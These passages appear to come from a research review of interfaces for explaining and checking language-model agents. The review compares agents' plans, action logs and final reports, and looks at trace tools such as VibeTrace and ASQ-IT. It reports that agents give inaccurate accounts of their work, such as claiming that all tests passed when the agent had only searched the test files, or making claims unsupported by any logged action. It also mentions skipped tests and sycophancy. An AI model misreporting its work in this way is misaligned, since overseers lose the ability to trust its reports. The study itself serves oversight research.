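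Individual cases are easier to interpret. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. A researcher checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found no action in the log to support 63 of them. The share among all claims is probably lower. A language model judging the same 99 claims accepted 66, while the researcher accepted 36, so automating the check this way could let many unsupported claims through.

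This study tested plans and final reports. It did not test whether the reasoning behind each action was faithful, which would have been difficult because only 11.5% of the recorded sessions contained any separate reasoning text, typically about 40 characters long. Users may often see a summary of the reasoning instead of the original.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cannot say why reports drift towards the plan. Training may contribute, since a reward for passing tests does not encourage accurate reports, and a reward model trained on people's preferences could favour reports that merely sound complete. They recommend showing the plan, log and report together, and marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. They did not test such a display on users.

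### Which designs carry over

Showing selected behaviour should carry over in principle, because viewers need only a record of what the agent did. The existing methods for choosing which moments to show are harder to transfer. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by their Q-values, so for a language-model agent a designer would need another way to tell which of 59 actions matter. None of these studies compared selected moments with random ones.

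The evidence for comparison is better because the path maps changed what people concluded. A related approach is to rerun part of the task. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which lets users return to an earlier point in a coding agent's run and start a second branch from there. This resembles the forced actions in COViz, but a language model usually picks its tokens with some randomness. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs, a useless correction will still appear to work half the time, so users would need several reruns to tell whether it helped.

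Letting users ask questions about an agent's behaviour also looks promising. A system like ASQ-IT could search a log for moments when an agent edited a file and never ran the tests, without relying on the agent's own account. Asking the agent directly is more flexible but produces more text that may be inaccurate. None of these studies tested which approach leads to better judgements. Rachum and colleagues' proposal to score whole behaviours could also cover habits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but it has not been tested in a user study.

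All these interfaces explain a particular run or task, whereas much of the earlier research was meant to explain a policy. Someone who reads a trace may learn that an agent skipped the tests this time, but not whether its training made this a habit. Researchers could test what people learn about the policy by asking them to predict what the agent will do on a new task, or to identify which of several rewards it was trained on. None of the user studies of these interfaces included either test.
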